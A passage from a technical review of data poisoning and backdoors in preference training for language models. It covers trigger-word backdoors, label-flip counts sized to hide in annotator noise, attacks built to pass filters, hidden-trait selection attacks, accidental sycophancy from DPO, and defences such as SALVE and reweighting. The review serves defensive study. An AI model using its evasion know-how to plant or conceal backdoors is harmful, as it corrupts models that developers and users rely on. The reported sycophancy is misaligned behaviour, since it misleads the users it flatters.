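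But ten flips achieve little. The reward model now gives the better response an 82% chance of winning instead of 87%, so it still ranks the two correctly. In the ideal solution behind DPO, training multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the attack lowers that factor from $e^{19}$ to $e^{15}$, and the trained model almost never gives the worse response in either case. The attacker needs 74 flips to erase the gap. The developer could detect that many by counting wrong labels, but only if they knew which topic to examine and had someone recheck its labels.

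An attacker does better where honest annotators disagree. If 55% of annotators prefer one response and 45% the other, the log-odds gap is only 0.20, and ten flips erase it. The standard deviation is now 7.0, so ten flips are 1.4 standard deviations, and about 7 in 100 clean topics would show a larger excess. Rechecking the labels would not help much, because the recheckers would disagree too.

Small topics are also vulnerable. With $n$ comparisons and an honest error rate of $\eta$, erasing the gap takes $n(\frac{1}{2}-\eta)$ flips, which is

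$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(\tfrac{1}{2}-\eta\big)}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

standard deviations, or $1.1\sqrt{n}$ at a 13% error rate. In a topic with eight comparisons, three extra flips are enough, and they lie only 3.1 standard deviations out.

A secret trigger is the extreme case, because no honest comparison contains it and the attacker supplies every label. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, about 184 of the 212 comparisons with "SUDO" are labelled wrongly, where honest annotators would have mislabelled about 28. This excess is 32 standard deviations, but only someone who groups the comparisons by that word would see it. Adding correctly labelled comparisons with the trigger would make the group look more normal, but it would also weaken the trigger's effect. In this simple model, the ranking reverses only if most of the triggered labels are wrong, so an attacker can't match the honest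 error rate and still have a working backdoor.

These calculations assume that the developer knows the honest error rate and that it is the same for every topic. If honest rates vary between topics with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard deviation of the count rises from 4.8 to 11. Ten flips then amount to only 0.9 standard deviations, but 74 flips still amount to 6.7.

An outside reward model gives similar results without anyone rechecking labels. If it rejects 22.9% of honest labels, as Skywork-Reward-V2 did on UltraFeedback, it would reject about 46 of the 200, give or take 6. Ten random flips would add about 5 rejections, too few to notice, while 74 would add about 40. A rough check of every topic is therefore practical, and it should catch an attacker who tries to reverse a clear preference in a topic of this size.

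### Attacks built with the filter in mind

The classic test of adaptive attackers used classifiers instead of preference data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, let an attacker add 3% poisoned examples to the training data of a spam classifier and of a classifier for film reviews. They assumed a strong attacker, who had the clean training data, the test set and full knowledge of the training procedure. The defender discarded the most anomalous examples before training, according to one of five measures:

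- distance from the centre of the example's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres;
- training loss;
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Attacks built to pass these filters raised the spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% and the review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Every older attack tested failed against the filters, so testing only those attacks would have made the filters look effective.

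Koh and colleagues found that poisoned points can each look normal if the attacker coordinates them. Poisons that sit close together pass a neighbour-based filter, and they don't necessarily have a high loss under the model trained on them. They argue that anomaly detectors suit points that go wrong independently, for example through natural noise. Honest annotators' mistakes fit that description well, but an attacker's poisons do not.

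Comparisons differ from this setting in several ways. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker could invent new examples, whereas an annotator might only be able to flip labels. The attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate rather than plant one behaviour. The poisoned examples only had to pass automatic filters, so some might have looked odd to a person. On the other hand, attackers on preference data have far more honest noise to hide in. The 24% figure doesn't carry over to comparisons, but the gap between the older attacks and the adaptive ones is a good reason to distrust any detector tested only on the older ones.

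A filter can fail even when the attacker did nothing to avoid it. Jian and Yang ran three outlier detectors on the images from their clean-label attack, using features from two encoders, and removed the 10% of images that each detector rated most unusual. Random removal would catch 10% of the poison. The best detector caught 8.5% with one encoder and 12.9% with the other, and the other two detectors caught less than 1%.

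The isolation forests that Duan and colleagues tested also did worse than chance, possibly again because the poisoned comparisons were crowded together. In one of these two tasks the poisoned images all showed cars, and in the other they all showed traffic lights. Several poisoned comparisons could also share one photograph, so each would have close neighbours.

The attack is limited by its assumption that the attacker has the model's starting weights. When Jian and Yang reused poisons made for one model on three others, the success rate rose by 12 to 58.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task, compared with a success rate of up to 98% on the original model. Compressing the images before training kept the success rate low when the goal was to misname a car's colour, even with 8% of the data poisoned. The other two attacks still worked after compression, though one needed more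 poisoned data. A developer can therefore weaken some clean-label attacks without detecting them, by changing the data in ways that preserve its meaning.

### Ordinary comparisons that add up

The selection attack by Aden-Ali and colleagues uses only honest comparisons. They explain that the log-probability of a response is roughly the product of two vectors, one for the model's standing instructions and one for the prompt and response. Almost every comparison therefore correlates very slightly, positively or negatively, with any given instruction. Training on a subset of comparisons that consistently correlate in the same direction makes the model act as if it had been given that instruction.

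Some invented numbers show why such a lean is hard to spot. Suppose a feature averages 0 in honest comparisons, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.03 in the attacker's subset. For a single comparison, the AUROC is 0.508, barely above chance. Over 25,000 comparisons, the average has a standard error of 0.006, so the subset's average is 4.7 standard errors from the honest one. A developer who guessed the hidden instruction could do much better, because every selected comparison scores high on the attacker's own measure.

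Aden-Ali and colleagues removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, so the effect did not come from a few obvious cases. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the subsets chosen for flattery and malice each held 25,000 of the 740,000 comparisons. Both had a stronger effect than a random subset on all five models tested.

The main limit of this attack is that the attacker has to curate the data, because the whole training set is the poison. An annotator who controls 0.5% of the comparisons can't produce this effect.

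The developer's training settings also affect whether the hidden trait transfers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found no transfer when DPO's penalty on drift, $\beta$, was small, and stronger transfer as it grew. When the trait did transfer, it did so more strongly with LoRA than with full-model training. A large $\beta$ and LoRA both hold a model close to its starting point, which one might expect to protect it. Koh and colleagues had noticed that more regularization could also make classifiers easier to poison. How large $\beta$ must be for transfer is not settled, though, since Blank and colleagues describe the original selection experiments as using a low $\beta$ with a high learning rate.

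Something similar has happened by accident. Blank and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model trained with DPO on about 260,000 comparisons. When they objected to its correct answers to factual questions, it abandoned those answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

They then searched the data for the cause. Only 4% of the comparisons had more than one turn of conversation, and only 11 involved a user correcting a fact. The model did not wrongly back down in any of those. If anything, the labels discouraged sycophancy. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

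The explanation was who had written the responses. In about half of the data, a large Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response and a very small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when all of its labels were swapped. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates, on a log scale, accounted for 76% of the variation in the results.

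This explains why removing 60,000 suspicious comparisons did not help. A random 75,000 comparisons from the affected half were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing the sycophancy. The comparisons that the selection method rated most sycophantic were also hardly worse than the rest. Training on the top 25,000 made the model at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000.

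Nobody intended this effect, and the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could produce any trait this way. But someone who publishes a synthetic dataset chooses which models write the responses. A developer who knows which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses can check for this by testing those models for the same traits, and Blank and colleagues suggest pairing models with similar levels of sycophancy.

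### When the defender knows the attack

Even full knowledge of an attack may not be enough to filter it out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on supervised fine-tuning data, so its results apply to comparisons only by analogy. The attacker uses a model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom to write short answers to about 52,000 everyday prompts. None of the answers openly mentions the target, but models trained on them often name it when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country.

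The researchers gave a language-model judge a full description of the attack, including the target, and it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A judge without this description flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in an older attack that used a strange trigger word. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the trained models, named the target after each defence.

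| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Spectral filter | Classifier trained on the poison | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 72% | 34% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 78% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 65% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 36% | 52% |

Having another model reword every answer cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three of the four targets, although it helped less with the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the effects of both rewording and the judge marginal, which is fair only for the judge.

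The spectral filter's failure is weak evidence about rare poison, because these datasets were 100% poisoned and had no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. In a smaller test, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This is therefore another attack that a curator could carry out but one annotator among many could not.

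The poison was probably not hidden, either. For example, the informed judge caught a pro-British answer that listed "Bin liners" among party supplies, which the rewording changed to "Trash bags". *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post about a closely related attack, says that its version "isn't strictly subliminal" because the answers keep associations with the target. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work also found subtle traces in the Phantom Transfer data, which language-model judges and people could often identify by reading. A few Britishisms don't prove that a single answer was poisoned, but a pattern of them across thousands of answers would be evidence of poisoning.

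Draganov and colleagues also asked trained models directly about their preferences. A judge noticed something wrong in every test of the poisoned models and in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the poisoned preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Reading the dataset as a whole

If many comparisons share a hidden purpose, a single description may fit all of them. SALVE, the method introduced in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looks for that description before anyone trains on the data. It searches for the plain-language instruction that would make an untouched model agree best with the dataset:

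1. Freeze the model and put a block of adjustable numbers, called a soft prompt, where its standing instructions would go. Adjust the numbers to lower the DPO loss on the dataset.
2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions in words.
3. Build the answer one sentence at a time. At each step, generate many possible next sentences and keep those that give the lowest loss on a sample of the data.

The theory is simplest for supervised data. Suppose a model with hidden instructions $s^*$ wrote the answers. The average loss under some other instructions $s$ is then

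$$L(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

$H$ does not depend on $s$. The second term measures how much the answers under $s$ differ from those under $s^*$. It is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so the true instructions fit the data best. A related result holds for selected comparisons, but only if the selection scores replace the ordinary labels. For ordinary preference data, the support for the method is therefore more experimental than theoretical.

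The researchers tried SALVE on the subsets selected for flattery and malice, with five models and three attempts per model. A second language model read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training would change the model's behaviour. A third checked whether any guess named the hidden trait. For almost every model, at least one attempt scored well. One recovered instruction told the model to act as a malevolent AI that inflicts suffering, which is close to the trait the selection targeted. Other attempts failed, and one on the flattery data produced only a remark about a good film. Scores on randomly chosen comparisons were almost always near zero, so false alarms seem rare.

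SALVE worked without any individual comparison having to look suspicious, which makes it a real defence against selection attacks. In tests on number sequences, the researchers also diluted poisoned data with unrelated data. As a defender would want, SALVE identified the hidden trait at about the same concentrations at which training on the mixture still changed a model's behaviour.

A rare backdoor is harder for SALVE to find. SALVE normally judges candidate instructions on 256 examples. If 0.5% of the data were poisoned, a sample of that size would contain 1.3 poisoned examples on average, and 28% of samples would contain none. One short instruction also has to summarise the entire dataset, and describing what makes answers helpful would lower the loss much more than describing 212 odd labels. The researchers acknowledge that a recovered instruction may capture only a dataset's most salient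 effects. They have studied only datasets built to contain a hidden trait, and they name accidental effects like the one in OLMo 3 as a next step.

### Detectors that no adaptive attacker has tried to beat

If a detector fails against an attacker who ignored it, it will also fail against one who knows about it, since the informed attacker can do at least as well. Success against the first attacker is much weaker evidence that the detector would stop the second. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker tries to evade the detector, therefore matter most for the detectors with the best results. On preference data, all of those results come from attackers who did not adapt to the detector.

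| Detector | Best result on comparisons | Opponent in that test |
|---|---|---|
| High training loss | Finds most scattered flips | Random label flips |
| Low training loss | Catches about 60% of the most efficient triggered poisons | An attacker who ignored the filter |
| Influence scores | AUROC of 0.80 for length bias | A simulated biased labeller |
| Ranking by activations | Cuts an unwanted behaviour by 63% | None, as the behaviour arose by accident |
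| Committee of outside reward models | Improves models trained on the filtered data | None, as nobody planted any poison |
| SALVE | Names the hidden trait for almost every model | A selection attack that ignored SALVE |

The table omits outlier statistics because they have had no comparable success on preference data. Outlier detectors did badly against the attacks by Wu, Wang and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, even though the attacker made no effort to evade them.

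A detector can pass an adaptive test, because evading it may require the attacker to give something up, as with the low-loss filter, or to have information the attacker lacks. Influence scores, for example, depend on a validation set that the developer can choose after receiving the data and keep private. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the test set as a worst case, but few real attackers would have anything like it.

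How much imitating noise limits an attacker is easiest to estimate when the detector is an outside reward model. If the model rejects 22.9% of honest labels, it would accept a flipped label on about 9,700 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's data, far more than the 212 the attacker needs. But if 13% of honest labels are wrong and the model rejects most of those, more than half of those flips would correct a mistake. Many of the rest would be close calls, where neither response is much more harmful than the other. An attacker restricted to such flips would have a hard time teaching a model to prefer harmful answers, though nobody has measured how hard it would be.

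## What happens to the trained model when flagged comparisons are removed, relabelled or down-weighted?

These detectors all flag many honest comparisons along with the poisoned ones, so a developer has to decide how to treat the flagged set. Removing it discards useful data but rarely does much harm. Relabelling, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses, should work best against a trigger, but it introduces an error wherever the detector flagged an honest, correctly labelled comparison. Down-weighting keeps the labels but reduces their effect on the model, so the poison still has some influence. Researchers have tested down-weighting mostly on randomly flipped labels.

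### The same flags, handled three ways

A realistic list of flags comes from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduces a weighting method called RW-DPO. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random in 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. RW-DPO flagged about 2,540 comparisons, and 24% of those were flips. If every other label was correct, the possible responses would change the dataset like this:

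| Response to the flags | Comparisons left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 19,852 | 1,985 | 10.0% |
| Remove | 17,311 | 1,374 | 7.9% |
| Relabel | 19,852 | 3,304 | 16.6% |
| Halve the weight | equivalent to 18,580 | equivalent to 1,680 | 9.0% |

Relabelling makes this dataset worse, because it corrects 611 labels and makes 1,930 correct ones wrong. It reduces the number of wrong labels only when more than half of the flags are right. For relabelling to beat removal here, at least 90% of the flags would have to be right, since a relabelled comparison is worth keeping only if it is less likely to be wrong than the rest of the data. Removal lowers the share of wrong labels whenever the flags are more accurate than random picks.

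The ranking changes when the wrong labels share a trigger. Take a detector that catches 170 of Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisons and wrongly flags 2,116 other comparisons:

| Response | Triggered labels favouring harm | Triggered labels opposing it | Effect on the 2,116 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 42 | 0 | Lost |
| Relabel | 42 | 170 | Reversed |
| Halve the weight | 42 in full, 170 at half weight | 0 | Half lost |

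After removal, the 42 remaining poisons all still favour the harmful response when the trigger is present. In the two-feature reward model, unanimous labels keep raising the trigger's weight however few they are, though 42 of them would do it slowly. Halving the weight of the flagged poisons also slows this learning but doesn't stop it. Relabelling gives the model 170 examples in which the harmless response wins despite the trigger, against 42 in which it loses. The best fit then favours the harmless response by $\log(170/42) \approx 1.4$, which removes the backdoor. However, relabelling also introduces up to 2,116 new label errors, 5% of the dataset, or fewer if some of the false alarms were already mislabelled by accident. Nobody appears to have compared removal, relabelling and down-weighting on a real backdoor.

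### How much removal has helped

Removing flagged comparisons has brought modest gains. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias worked with about 8,500 pairs of very short summaries, without the posts they summarised, and measured influence on 100 validation pairs. Dropping 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5%, which could be chance, and after they dropped 15%, accuracy was about the same as with all the data. Removing good comparisons had a much larger effect. When they dropped the 30% they had ranked most helpful by gradient similarity, the reward model did no better than guessing.

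Removing only the comparisons with the worst influence may also be the wrong rule. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. After each epoch, they computed each training comparison's influence on 3,000 validation comparisons, leaving out the Hessian, and sorted the training data into thirds by influence. They then continued training on one third at a time and tracked the results on 300 test comparisons.

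- On the third that pushed most against the validation set, the test loss rose and the average margin fell below zero.
- On the third that agreed with it most, the test loss fell and then rose again, while the average margin kept growing. The model was becoming very sure of a few comparisons and worse on many others.
- On the middle third, the loss fell and the margin grew steadily.

The truncated influence function keeps comparisons in the middle of the influence ranking and drops those at both ends. Computing it took about ten hours for 5,000 comparisons on a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quantities that took five minutes to compute. One is the DPO margin. The other is the difference between a comparison's loss under the model being trained and its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. They kept only comparisons in the middle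 range of both.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the selected 64% of the data produced answers that beat the starting model's 84.0% of the time. The win rate was 77.6% with all the data, 74.8% with a random 64%, and 82.7% with the 64% that an outside reward model preferred. A model trained only on the discarded comparisons still won 64.3% of the time, so many of them were useful. Stricter thresholds eventually made the results worse.

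Zhang and colleagues planted no poison, but dropping both ends of their loss-difference ranking should remove poisoned comparisons if the model has learned the backdoor. These comparisons have a much lower loss under the poisoned model than under a clean one, which puts them at one end of the ranking. Honest comparisons that happen to contain the trigger lie at the other end, so they would be removed too, while honest mistakes without the trigger would stay. The method needs a second model that is free of poison, but Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a fifth of the same dataset, where a real attacker's comparisons would have been as common as in the rest.

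In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's activations to choose which comparisons to remove. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. The dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The researchers looked for features whose activations differed most between chosen and rejected responses in about 102,000 safety comparisons, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32. A comparison scores high if its chosen response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than its rejected response does.

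They removed the lowest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models:

| Share removed | 1 billion: by features | 1 billion: at random | 3 billion: by features | 3 billion: at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 4% | 94.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

The numbers are safety scores on RewardBench. The gains are noticeable but small, given that randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels raised the smaller model's score by almost a point. Shi and colleagues think that removing more comparisons helped less because it discarded rare borderline cases.

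Shi and colleagues also used the same scores for an attack, flipping the highest-scoring comparisons. With 0.5% flipped, the smaller model's safety score fell to 83.1, while its chat score barely changed. Flipping a comparison reverses the sign of its score, so the flipped comparisons should rank lowest and be the first the filter removes, provided the autoencoder and reward model were trained without the poisoned data. Shi and colleagues ran the filter only on the original data, so it still needs to be tested on the flipped comparisons.

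### Relabelling on a model's advice

Switching labels had a larger effect than removing them in Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, and flipping weak preferences improved the reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain from training a reward model on all the original labels, then flipping every label that still contradicted its predictions. This flipped 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a summary dataset. Scores after DPO rose from 51.0 to 55.7 on the first and from 59.4 to 60.2 on the second. The researchers conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. This is plausible for data as noisy as Anthropic's, though labels that agree with a reward model may also just be easier to learn.

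Developers already filter preference data on a large scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers kept about 5 million comparisons whose labels agreed with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and a second automatic check. They also tried to reuse the discarded comparisons by flipping their labels. Many of these comparisons may have no correct label, however, and flipping the label of a tie only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Cho and colleagues point out that most correction methods neglect pairs that carry no information about preference.

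Relabelling is dangerous when the model used to flag comparisons has learned the trigger, because it then flags honest comparisons that contain the trigger. If a dataset had 212 poisoned comparisons and 50 honest ones with the trigger, flipping those 50 would leave 262 poisoned comparisons and no honest ones with the trigger. Deleting the 50 would at least not add poisoned comparisons.

### Weighting by fragility

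Pathmanathan and colleagues ended their study of DPO backdoors by calling for a training objective that resists poisoning. The weighting methods published since then come closest to this, although their designers built them to handle noise rather than poisoning.

GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization), by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, gives less weight to comparisons whose margin is fragile. For each batch, it finds the direction $v$ in which a change to the model's weights $\theta$ would raise the average margin fastest, takes a small step $\rho$ the opposite way, and measures how much each margin drops:

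$$\Gamma_i = M_i(\theta) - M_i(\theta - \rho v), \qquad w_i = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma_i)$$

$M_i$ is the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. A large drop $\Gamma_i$ means a small weight $w_i$. The extra pass roughly doubles the time per training step.

When 20% of labels were flipped at random, the flipped comparisons had 16.9% less weight than the others at the end of the first epoch. This is equivalent to reducing the flipped share from 20% to 17.2%, and an attacker could offset it by adding a fifth more poisoned comparisons. Of the fifth of comparisons with the lowest weights, 70% were clean.

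It is also unclear why flips should be fragile. In a linear model like the two-feature one, a step against the average lowers the margins of comparisons that agree with the majority and raises those of the flips, so the flips would get more weight. In the language model, the ranking depended mostly on the size of each comparison's gradient, and flipped comparisons may have had larger gradients.

The next table shows how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model correctly ranked test comparisons from Anthropic's data. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that adjusts the weights to guard against unreliable comparisons. The length-dependent flips favoured shorter responses.

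| Flipped labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

GAPO beats Dr. DPO by about a point or less when preference labels are flipped at random. Flips that follow a pattern harm every method much more, and when 40% of labels are flipped this way, GAPO does no better than ordinary DPO.

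### Weighting by reliability

RW-DPO gives every comparison a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and uses $1-w$ in place of the flip probability in FA-DPO's formula. FA-DPO predicts that probability from features such as length, while RW-DPO estimates each $w$ directly and penalizes values below 1. Without the penalty, RW-DPO could treat every label that contradicts the model's predictions as unreliable.

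The method divides each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins. Call the result $z$. On the first pass,

$$w = \frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-e^{-|z|}} \quad\text{if } z < -c, \qquad w = 1 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

The language-model experiments used a cut-off $c$ of 0.85. At that setting, a comparison whose margin is two spreads below zero gets a reliability $w$ of 0.66, and further passes can lower it, though never below 0.54. A comparison with a reliability of 0.5 has no effect on training, so the strongest disagreements have almost none. Other settings allow $w$ to reach 0, which reverses the label completely.

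In simulations with a linear model, the researchers measured the angle between the learned direction of preference and the true one. The angle determines how the model ranks responses. Converted to degrees, the averages are:

| Flips | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–40% | 21.9° | 21.6° | 21.7° | 8.6° |
| Tied to an unrelated feature, 10–40% | 33.9° | 33.1° | 32.4° | 8.8° |
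| Only clear-cut comparisons, 5–10% | 8.6° | 6.4° | 5.3° | 4.5° |

RW-DPO helps most with clear-cut flips, though it looks better on random flips by the researchers' main measure, which also counts over- and underconfidence. When 40% of labels were flipped along an unrelated feature, no method recovered the right direction. On clear-cut flips, a setting that allows full reversal corrected 27–85% of them, and 98–99% of its reversals were right, which is accurate enough for relabelling. However, real margins are much less informative than simulated ones.

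The language-model test used only random flips. Against a DPO model trained on clean labels, RW-DPO models won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons after training with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%. These win rates are poor evidence that a method has found the bad labels. RW-DPO also won 52.8% of the time with no flipped labels, so finding the flips can explain only part of its advantage. PLC-DPO did about as well as RW-DPO overall, although its final corrections fell no more heavily on flipped comparisons than on clean ones.

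### Random noise and deliberate attacks

The GAPO and RW-DPO papers report no tests on targeted poison. GAPO's length-dependent flips resemble an attack on answer length, but they occur at rates of 10% or more, and no attacker chooses the comparisons most useful to them. *TPO* (2026) includes an attack that selects flips by margin, but this attack also starts at 10% of the data, and the paper measures average accuracy rather than a planted behaviour.

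RW-DPO should fail to stop a backdoor that the model has already learned, because the poisoned comparisons then have a positive margin and keep their full weight, while honest comparisons containing the trigger lose most of theirs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* acknowledges that label flips that depend on a feature can distort the first fit, and that the method then stays near that fit. Starting the weighting early might help. In the language-model runs, it began after 43 of 621 updates, when a model trained on data with 0.5% poison would have seen about 14 poisoned comparisons. The model may not have learned the trigger by then, but the method's flags were also less accurate early in training.

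Methods that assume a fixed rate of random flips have a different weakness. If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, rDPO (robust DPO) replaces the loss $\ell(m)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label, so the errors cancel. When 0.5% of the comparisons are poisoned, the correction is tiny. The errors also don't cancel on prompts that contain the trigger, because nearly all of those labels are wrong.

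*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tested one such correction, Dr. DPO, against targeted flips and found that its robustness to random flips did not carry over. Dr. DPO gives more weight to easy comparisons, so if the attacker flips those, it can favour the poisoned comparisons. Two methods built for changes in the data distribution were more stable, but they moved the model away from the ordinary DPO result when there was no attack. The paper's proposed defences have guarantees for any fixed set of up to $K$ flips, even if the attacker knows the defence. The paper is the most relevant evidence on weighting so far, and it is a reason not to rely on a method just because it tolerates noise.

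### Who loses when a filter works

Suppose 200 comparisons, none of them poisoned, concern a question on which annotators split 120 to 80, and a filter flags all 80 minority labels because a reward model disagrees with them. A model trained on the original labels would learn log-odds of $\log(120/80) = 0.41$ in favour of the majority answer, a mild preference. Halving the weight of the minority labels raises the log-odds to 1.10. Removing or relabelling them leaves no dissent, and training can push the log-odds up without limit. The model would then treat a contested question as settled, and would probably score better on ordinary accuracy tests as a result.

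Removal also discards unusual cases, as Shi and colleagues suspected when removing more data stopped helping. An agreement rule like the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2 particularly disadvantages people whose honest choices both automatic checks reject. Down-weighting preserves more of these people's influence on the trained model than removal or relabelling does, but it also preserves more of an attacker's.

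An attacker could also use the filter to get honest comparisons on a topic deleted. Suppose the topic again has 200 comparisons, and an outside reward model rejects 22.9% of honest labels. Flipping 40 labels raises its rejections from about 46 to about 68, nearly four standard deviations above normal. A developer who deletes every suspicious topic would then remove 160 honest comparisons along with the 40 poisoned ones. The attack works even if no poisoned comparisons reach training, and it removes four honest comparisons for each label flipped.

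An attacker could also corrupt the validation set. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of their validation labels at random, the selected data became steadily less useful, though it often still beat the full dataset. Min and colleagues' reversed ranking suggests that deliberately chosen flips could do more damage. At worst, the model might end up like Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's reward model, which did no better than guessing after losing the most helpful 30% of its training data. No one seems to have tested either kind of attack on a preference filter.

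### A review procedure

The evidence favours using automatic scores to decide what people should read, and changing labels only after they have read it.

1. Score each comparison with models that did not train on it. Put all of an annotator's comparisons in one fold, and add an outside reward model chosen after the data arrived. Rando and Tramèr's accuracy figures support this, but a direct test on triggered text comparisons is missing.

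2. Group the rejected labels by annotator, source, topic and common phrases, and look for groups with unusually high rejection rates. The case for this is mostly arithmetic. The nearest experiment is Xiao and Aranguri's removal of comparisons by source model.

3. Have people relabel a sample from each suspicious group, mixed with comparisons from ordinary groups, without seeing the original labels or knowing which group is which. Min and colleagues' blind check shows that this can separate bad labels from good ones. Twenty comparisons are enough to expose a trigger. If honest annotators err 13% of the time, the chance of finding ten or more wrong labels among 20 is below 1 in 10,000. For contested topics, several people should judge each comparison, so that the developer can tell a split from an error. Clean-label poison will pass this check.

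4. Where the sample confirms a problem, have people relabel the rest of the group, or remove it if that costs too much. Keep the groups that pass. Down-weighting suits groups that remain in doubt, but nobody has shown that it stops a backdoor. Human relabelling should work against a trigger for the reason given earlier, though that too is untested.

5. Retrain from the original starting model, and train a second model after removing the same number of comparisons at random. Test both on ordinary prompts, on contested topics, and on prompts containing any suspicious phrase that the grouping turned up. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias and Shi and colleagues both used random removal as a control, and it showed how little of some gains came from the choice of comparisons. Neither pair of experiments included a backdoor, and no published study has taken backdoored text comparisons through the whole procedure.
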